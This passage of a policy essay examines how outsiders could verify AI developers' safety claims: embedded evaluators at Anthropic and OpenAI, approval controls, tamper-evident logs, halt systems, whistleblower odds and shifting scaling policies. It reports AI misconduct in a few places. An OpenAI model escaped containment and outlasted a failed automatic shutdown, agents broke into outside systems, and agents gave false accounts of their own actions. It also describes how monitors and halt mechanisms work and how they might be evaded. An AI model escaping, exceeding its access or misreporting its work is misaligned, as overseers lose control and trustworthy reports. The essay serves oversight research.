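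While at Anthropic, METR also compared one of the company's public statements with the confidential version. The statement appeared in a section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

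Brinsa adds that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator as 1.97. METR thought that calling this roughly two would have informed readers better than calling it less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

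A prosecutor would have trouble calling the public sentence false, because the central estimate was below two and Anthropic could argue that its wording was reasonable and in good faith. Yet readers would have thought the company was further from a factor of two than its own staff believed. A ban on false statements mainly deters provable lies, whereas an evaluator who has the private version can object to a technically accurate sentence that gives the wrong impression. Here the objection came in November, about three months after publication. On 10 November, five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

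METR had also reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report. METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions for this work, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines its updated review anticipated. An outside reviewer can therefore lead a company to change what it says, even without legal power over the company.

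### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would send assessors. OpenAI also published protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

The assessors at OpenAI have more specific assignments than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its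 work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for running the pilot voluntarily. But he points out that Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, and the pilot falls short of that. Apollo and Transluce will learn a good deal about how OpenAI's models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. But neither has described a plan to check how much compute the company uses for research or who approves a training run, which are the claims a competitor would want verified during a pause.

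Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a design that could cover such claims. The developer would first state its safety claims, and evaluators would then try to verify or falsify them. This makes embedded evaluation similar to software attestation, except that people check the claims instead of a hash comparison. Apollo is concerned with claims about models that secretly work against their developers, but a developer could also state that it had stopped all training above a certain size, and evaluators could ask to see its schedules, budgets and logs.

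### Who should appoint the evaluators

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

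The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic is the weaker one. METR took no payment for the assessment, and it publicly criticised the wording of Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave. Anthropic could end METR's access just when a finding would damage the company most. Ending access suddenly would at least warn the public, provided METR was free to announce it.

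One remedy is to have the government do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators could have access that a developer could not revoke, and could punish a refusal to answer. But they would need the expertise that groups such as METR have spent years building, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that government has little of it.

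Other proposals keep private experts but give them public backing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that choose to take part. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. An article in Lawfare describes a stricter version, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that checks the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. For a pause among American companies, compulsory membership matters more than certification, because developers could otherwise opt out and keep training.

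Competing companies may accept a shared evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, without having to show those models to the other three companies.

A foreign government would have less reason to trust such an arrangement. METR is an American organisation, and evaluators employed by the US government would be even less convincing to China. China could ask to send its own evaluators, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to give them employee-like access. It redacted evidence from METR's report because the evidence might help other developers, and some of those developers are Chinese companies.

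## Coordination inside the developer: who must approve, know and stay silent

The people who work on a developer's training runs know more about them than outside evaluators do, including the six METR sent to Anthropic. Baker and colleagues note that a large AI project typically involves hundreds of people. Some reserve the chips or approve the spending, while others prepare the data or restart the job when hardware fails. To start a forbidden run in secret, a developer would have to win their cooperation or mislead them about the purpose of their work.

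Defeating the technical checks also takes people. A state trying to get around the security features in its chips might need engineers to find a weakness, technicians to tamper with the hardware, or someone to slip an altered design into a chip factory, and any of them could reveal the plan. How a company's staff and systems work together is therefore evidence about its conduct.

### Making sure nobody can act alone

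Suppose a developer states that no training run above 10^25 operations starts without two people's approval. It could enforce this rule in its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, by blocking any run above that size unless two people from different departments have signed it digitally. An auditor could read the scheduler's code, and a signed hardware report could show that the cluster had loaded that code. But one manager might hold both keys, or the second person might sign without reading the request. To check, the auditor could submit a few requests that the approvers should refuse.

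A verifier also needs to know who can overrule the reviewers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes a Safety Advisory Group that recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The statement "our Safety Advisory Group reviewed this model" would be true even if the leadership had rejected everything the group recommended. A verifier should therefore ask for the rejected recommendations and the date the board's committee learned of each one.

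OpenAI described more checkpoints in September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that the company's Astra model had to go through an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before more staff could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such checkpoints leave dated documents that a verifier can compare with the log of jobs to find, for example, a run that continued for a week before anyone wrote its safety documentation.

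Separation of duties means giving different people the power to request a run, approve it, release the chips and keep the record, so that one dishonest manager can't do all four alone. The control is much weaker if those people depend on the same manager for their pay and promotion, so an auditor needs to know who reports to whom as well as who has access to what.

All these controls depend on records that nobody can rewrite undetected. A tamper-evident log adds each new entry to a running hash, as a TPM does with its measurements, and the company can send the latest value to an outsider every evening so that the outsider can detect any later change to those entries. The company can still leave an event out or enter a false one at the time. Scher suggests that inspectors request selected meeting notes, code changes and workload records, and compare them with things outsiders can see, such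 as product releases.

### A halt order that works

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI could have sincerely stated before that day that it had an automatic shutdown.

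In November the company described a replacement. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
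2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it works again. This matters for attestation because an employee could not keep a forbidden job running simply by disabling the switch.

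The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, which may come much later than the problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a procedure in which the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't, the company expected them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds began, unless the monitoring system paused the job itself.

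Control Room also acts on model output, so it should stop reinforcement learning, which depends on that output, but not pre-training. A developer under a pacing rule would need to show that it could stop pre-training too.

An auditor can test a halt order more easily than most organisational claims, by choosing running jobs at random, ordering them to stop and timing how long they take. If the system failed one time in twenty, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be below 5%, so 59 straight successes would be good evidence that it fails less often than that. An auditor with a power meter could also order everything in a building to stop. If the chips in one hall kept drawing full power, they would be running work that the halt order didn't reach.

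Such tests show that a company can stop, but not that it will. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. Proof that OpenAI could stop would not have settled that dispute, which was about whether its promise to halt already applied.

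### The chance that nobody talks

If a developer does break a rule, somebody inside may report it. Suppose n people know about the violation and each independently reports it with probability p. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% | 59% |
| 50 | 95% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.004% | practically zero |

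If p is 2%, a secret shared by 50 people has about a 36% chance of being kept, and one shared by five people has a 90% chance. For the verifier to have a 95% chance of hearing about the secret, 149 people would have to know it.

The formula counts only people who know that the work breaks a rule, and hundreds of people can work on a training run without most of them knowing this. A technician who replaces a broken chip may not know what it was computing. An engineer may know every detail of the run but not what the company told the regulator. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could confine the secret to a small, carefully vetted group and keep its members under surveillance.

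The value of p is also a guess. Grimes has used nearly the same formula to estimate how long conspiracies last. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), p is the chance per unit of time that one conspirator gives the secret away, deliberately or by accident, for instance by releasing the wrong documents. Grimes's earlier *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) concludes that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would fail within decades. If p were 2% a year, 3,000 people would almost certainly give themselves away in the first year, so this conclusion implies a p far below 2%. If p were one in 10,000 a year, 50 people would have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret for a year, and a pause might last no longer than that.

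Grimes's model also assumes that each person leaks or stays silent independently of the others, which is doubtful too. Colleagues hear the same explanation from the same managers, and may all own shares that would lose value if the story came out. If the company's lawyers tell everyone that the run is lawful, 50 people may all stay silent for that reason.

A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff believe the lawyers, in which case nobody reports. Otherwise each person reports with probability 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of silence among 50 people rises from 36% to

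0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96^50 ≈ 56%.

With 500 people it is still 50%, whereas the original formula gives 0.004%. A large workforce is therefore weaker evidence than that formula suggests. Verifiers would do better to look for people with different managers, professions and interests than to count employees.

### Giving employees a reason to speak

Whistleblower programmes are meant to raise p. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of the claims their employer has made, because someone who has never read a declaration can't notice that it's false. They also propose that verifiers regularly meet employees in person, which makes it harder for the company to keep a potential whistleblower away from the verifiers. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also help. Reports would stay narrow and private, so that an employee could reveal a violation without publishing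 trade secrets.

California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but an employee may still fear for their career in a small industry. Baker and colleagues write that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short, including by suppressing whistleblowers. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000. That may not tempt a senior researcher whose equity is worth much more, so a reward scheme for AI would need either larger penalties or a separate fund.

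Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report one. A verifier could separately ask the person who reserved the chips, the person who approved the budget and the engineer on call what a particular job was for, then compare their answers with the log. The staff could agree on a story beforehand, but Baker and colleagues think people might struggle to tell it convincingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the plants they visit. The two sides can protect secrets by agreeing on a narrow set of questions in advance, but this makes the answers easier to rehearse.

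Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher notes that polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening staff, but would fund work on better detectors and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing the technology, because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right for a scheme that depends on employees' willingness to talk to inspectors.

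Whistleblowing and interviews can be used sooner than most technical methods because they need no new hardware. They work best within one country, where the law can protect the person who speaks. Under a treaty, the government running the secret project may also control the police and courts where the whistleblower lives. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from that state.

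### When AI agents do the work

Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If five people directing AI agents could do a project that used to need 50 informed people, the chance that everyone stayed silent in the 2% example would rise from 36% to 90%. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be needed even if AI could do all the engineering, including the organisation's leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee the AI systems. Only the leaders and overseers would be likely to know what the chips were computing.

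On the other hand, agents leave more evidence of how they coordinate than engineers, who can agree on a plan in conversation. Agents generally pass instructions to each other as text, which the developer can store. An auditor could use these messages, together with the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose, to trace who asked for what in far more detail than most people could remember. Because the developer controls these records, they need the same protection against tampering as the approvals. Agents running on undeclared chips would leave no records that a verifier could see. Scher observes that AI research has so far needed both experts and compute, but that once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only compute. Counting chips then matters more, because fewer people could reveal the project.

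A developer could also give its AI agents a channel for reporting violations to the verifier. But copies of one model would not be independent witnesses, because an instruction that convinced one copy that a run was lawful would probably convince the others. The developer could also train the model not to report violations. Agents have given false accounts of their own actions, so a verifier would have to check their reports against records the agents could not alter.

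### Sincere statements that are false

An executive can sign a false statement in good faith. OpenAI disclosed in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A manager who knew only about the monitored runs might honestly have told a regulator that the company monitored every such run. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. If OpenAI's leaders didn't know about it at the end of June, they could have sincerely denied any such incident then.

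Dean and Larsen list "internal conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about" among the risks that would remain even with better reporting rules. Asking more people is a partial remedy. Scher describes a scheme in which at least five employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that the organisation was neither doing nor planning any banned research. This would take few resources, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Managers could pick five people who knew nothing about such research. The scheme would be stronger if the verifier chose the signatories from the staff who ran the largest jobs.

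If penalties apply only to deliberate lies, an executive is safer not knowing. Dean and Larsen, however, expect real liability to make chief executives and boards check their statements much more carefully. The effect depends on what executives must certify. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Scher cites as a model, makes the heads of American public companies personally certify their financial reports, with criminal penalties for false certification. They must also certify that they have set up internal controls to bring important information to their attention. A similar duty for AI developers would make an executive answerable for never having asked who started the largest training jobs.

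## From a true statement today to conduct tomorrow

Every attestation describes the past or the present. An executive can truthfully certify on Monday that the company is running no large training job, then approve one on Tuesday. An operator can load different software an hour after a machine has reported its measurements. A company can rewrite its safety policy, and the managers who made a promise can leave. A competitor deciding whether to stop training mostly wants to know what the developer will do over the next few months, which an attestation doesn't cover.

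Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024), sets a standard that a developer might still be able to meet. Outsiders should be highly confident that an organisation does not currently plan to harm others with its AI, and confident that if its plans changed, there would be "visible signs of the change far enough in advance" for them to act. Under a pause, a developer would have to make resuming training slow enough or visible enough that others would notice before it had gained much, but it would not have to prove that it will never resume.

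### Ways to hold a developer to its word

The simplest measure is to ask for new reports regularly. A verifier can send a server a fresh random number every hour, and a developer can publish a new compute allocation statement every two weeks. The developer can still switch software or reassign chips at any moment without permission, and the verifier finds out only at the next report. A missing report has to count as a warning too, or the developer could hide a change by not reporting.

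Withholding a decryption key can prevent some changes. Anthropic's sketch describes a keyserver that withholds the key to a model's weights from unapproved software. If a regulator ran the keyserver, only the regulator could lift the restriction, and it could do so in minutes by approving a new version. The developer could get around the restriction with another copy of the weights or a new model trained outside the arrangement. A machine that had already decrypted the weights would keep running, so the approved software would have to stop and request a new key every day or so. Whoever holds the keys can shut the service down, and a developer might accept that from a domestic regulator subject to the courts but probably not from a competitor.

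Another approach is to require notice before a change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a revision, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders are guaranteed no advance notice. California's SB 53 allows even later publication, giving a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish its new framework and explain why it changed.

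Arms-control treaties usually require a country to give notice before it withdraws. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in February 2019 before leaving that August. The notice period gave other governments time to prepare, though it couldn't keep the United States in the treaty. It also didn't protect against secret breaches, and the United States justified leaving by accusing Russia of having deployed banned missiles. A developer could similarly publish the hash of each new software version 30 days before running it. Urgent security fixes could not wait that long, so somebody would have to review the exceptions.

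How long a legal duty lasts depends on who created it. Brundage noted in 2024 that Donald Trump intended to reverse President Biden's executive order requiring AI developers to report on their safety measures. Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025. A legislature usually needs months to repeal a statute. But SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow a framework that it writes itself, so the developer can change much of its duty by rewriting the framework. It could not change a waiting period fixed in the text of a statute this way. Developers could also sign contracts with each other that no party could alter alone, though a lawsuit over a breach might end years after the forbidden training run.

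A company's charter is harder to change than its policies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the company sold shares to the public in November, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

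Changing a Delaware charter normally takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote, and the founders could win that vote by themselves unless the charter required more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A listed company normally has to inform stockholders before such a vote, which would give outsiders some weeks of warning. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's stated purpose is too general to settle whether a particular training run may start. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a regulator or competitor that relied on it would have no claim of its own.

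### Promises with conditions

Developers have made many of their safety promises as if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defines these as promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those safeguards are missing. Its main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a huge scale. The developer would have to make sure that even determined users couldn't get this advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. If it couldn't, it should not deploy or even store the model.

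People who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on a commitment of this kind, but it is hard to judge whether the condition has been met. Ideally, untrained volunteers would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that test. Developers therefore use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and may leave a margin by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. A developer that interprets its own tests can conclude that the model hasn't reached that level, and so put off the duty without openly breaking its promise.

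Anthropic also makes commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

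Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Attested statements from its competitors could supply some of that information. A true statement about one company today could therefore affect how another company acts later.

### How quickly outsiders have to react

Brundage's phrase "far enough in advance" can be turned into a rough condition:

R + A + S < G

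R is the longest time before the next report, A is the time an audit needs to confirm a breach, S is the time others need to respond, and G is the time the developer needs to gain something lasting from the breach.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives a value for G. Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models faster and faster. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

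Suppose a developer publishes a compute allocation statement every 14 days, as Dean and Larsen suggest. If an audit takes 30 days and the response another 30 (both figures are only illustrative), the total delay is 74 days. A developer that secretly put its new model to work on the first day of a 60-day wait would face no response until 14 days after the wait ended. With a 90-day wait, others could step in 16 days before the end. Even then, the developer would have had 74 days of forbidden research, so a wait longer than the total delay only allows others to interrupt a breach.

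| Reporting arrangement | Days to report | Days to audit | Days to respond | Total | In time for a 60-day wait? | In time for a 90-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement every two weeks | 14 | 30 | 30 | 74 | No | Yes |
| Summary every three months | 91 | 30 | 30 | 151 | No | No |
| Risk report every six months | 182 | 30 | 30 | 242 | No | No |
| Evaluator on site, checking daily | 1 | 7 | 30 | 38 | Yes | Yes |

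The audit and response times in every row are illustrative, and real ones could be longer. METR took 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is longer than a 60-day wait. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and each may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. A change made just after the date a report describes could therefore stay out of the reports for about seven months. However, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

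Anthropic has also adopted a much shorter wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. A statement every two weeks would be useless for checking this, because the wait could end before the statement appeared. An evaluator with live access to the job log might notice a breach in time. A keyserver that blocked research jobs from using the new model for 14 days would enforce the wait without any reports.

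Häggström finds the wait absurdly inadequate, and supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude for AI to reach the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow. Parekh adds that Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These delays are real, but Anthropic can end them whenever it likes until it formalizes them. It calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as "steps which we hope to formalize over time".

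For a ban on large training runs, G depends on how many chips the developer can hide. To finish a forbidden run of C operations within T seconds, on chips that each do r operations a second, the number of chips it needs is

n = C / (r × T).

With C = 10^26, r = 10^15 and T = 74 days (about 6.4 million seconds), n is about 15,600 chips at full speed, or 39,000 at the more usual 40% of full speed. A developer that could hide more chips than that could finish the model before anyone responded. Faster checks let a verifier tolerate more missing chips, but someone still has to count the chips.

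The response time is the hardest of these numbers to promise, because it includes the time people need to agree on what to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, argues that the scenario's plan is only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how the United States and China could see each other's computing and how each could destroy the other's chips as a last resort, but it has almost no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one episode, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. One of the scenario's creators replied that transparency without such procedures would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a developer asked to stop training would want to know that a response to cheating would come within weeks, and nobody can estimate how long negotiations between two presidents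 would take.

### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when players can read each other's rules before they act. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause or train. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If both train, each gets 1. If only one trains, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by training, whether or not the other trains, so both train and get 1 point each instead of 3.

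In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program pauses if the other program is an exact copy of itself and trains if it isn't. When both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program trains, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The players don't have to trust each other's intentions, because each program reads the code that will determine the other player's choice.

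An exact-copy rule is fragile, since one extra comma in either program would make both train, and no two companies have identical rules. *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that reason about each other instead of comparing texts. The paper also applies the idea to human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws.

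Their results are often counterintuitive. Take a program that trains unless it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will pause. Two copies of it will both pause if the permitted length is great enough, even though one might expect them to wait for each other and then train. Let p be the statement "both programs pause". If there were a short enough proof of p, both programs would find it and pause, so p would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a formal system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. A proof of p therefore exists, and both programs find it.

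A more generous program pauses unless it can find a proof that the other program will train. By the same reasoning, two copies of it both train, because a proof that both will train would cause them to do so, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists. Anyone drafting conditional promises for companies should therefore be wary of judging them by how friendly they sound.

Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do so resembles the suspicious program. But companies can't search for proofs about each other, and if each of two companies waits for evidence that the other has paused, both could wait forever. They would need an agreement that takes effect for both on the same day.

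A company's bylaws, unlike a program, also depend on people to carry them out. Those people may interpret the bylaws differently, ignore them or amend them, and a court can enforce them only after somebody sues. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was reinstated and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. Someone who had read the bylaws would have known that the board could dismiss him, but could not have predicted from them that the decision would be reversed within a week.

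Some parts of a developer can work like a program, such as a scheduler that refuses unapproved jobs or a keyserver that withholds weights. Attestation satisfies the theory's assumption for these parts, because a matching hash shows that the code a competitor read is the code now running. In principle, two developers could each install a scheduler that blocked large training runs as long as it received valid attestations from the other's scheduler. Neither developer would have to go first, and either could resume as soon as the other did. But a broken network connection could end the pause for both, and neither scheduler would control a cluster that its owner had never connected to it.

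### How the promises have changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times.

| Date | Main changes to Anthropic's policy |
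|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between major evaluations from three months to six; replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far from the danger level |
| 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for weapons development by state programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
| 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
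| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors did; introduced risk reports and public safety goals |
| 2 April 2026 | Clarified that the AI research threshold means doubling the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
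| 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold again; guaranteed the full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes did not weaken the policy. The April 2026 revision, for example, gave the trustees more power. But others relaxed a rule at about the time it began to matter. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update extended the deadline to six months. It also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the month it first applied that standard, judging that these insiders made little difference to the risks in question.

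Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest test of Brundage's standard, and the company failed it. Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect, so people who relied on the old promise had no time to respond before it lapsed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had counted on when making important decisions.

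OpenAI's policy has moved in a similar direction. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the company's 2024 policy allowed it to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to develop further only those at "high" or below. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

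OpenAI's corporate structure took much longer to change. The company set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped what investors could earn from it. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and it completed the change in October 2025. The company did remove the cap on returns, but the process took ten months and outsiders influenced the result. The public therefore had much more warning when a promise was part of the company's legal structure, with public officials watching, than when it was in a policy.

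### Crossing the acceleration threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a normal ninefold improvement a year would become an 81-fold improvement. Because expecting such progress is enough, Anthropic could make this announcement without relying on what it had observed from current models.

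The announcement counts in the company's favour, because it could probably have argued for waiting until the evidence was clearer. But it came late under the timing condition. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic was past its early-warning threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the announcement. That gap is longer than any wait Amodei proposes.

Meeting the threshold also has milder consequences than a reader of the 2023 policy might expect. Under the current version, a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model, and the commitments that depend on competitors can apply. Anthropic has to pause only if the conditions of those commitments are met, and it decides for itself whether they are. A verifier relying on an if-then commitment therefore has to monitor the wording of the promised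 action as closely as that of the condition.

### When a rigid promise does harm

Anthropic had substantial reasons for its February rewrite. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had been slow to act. One company alone might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later. The research organisation RAND said that its own highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

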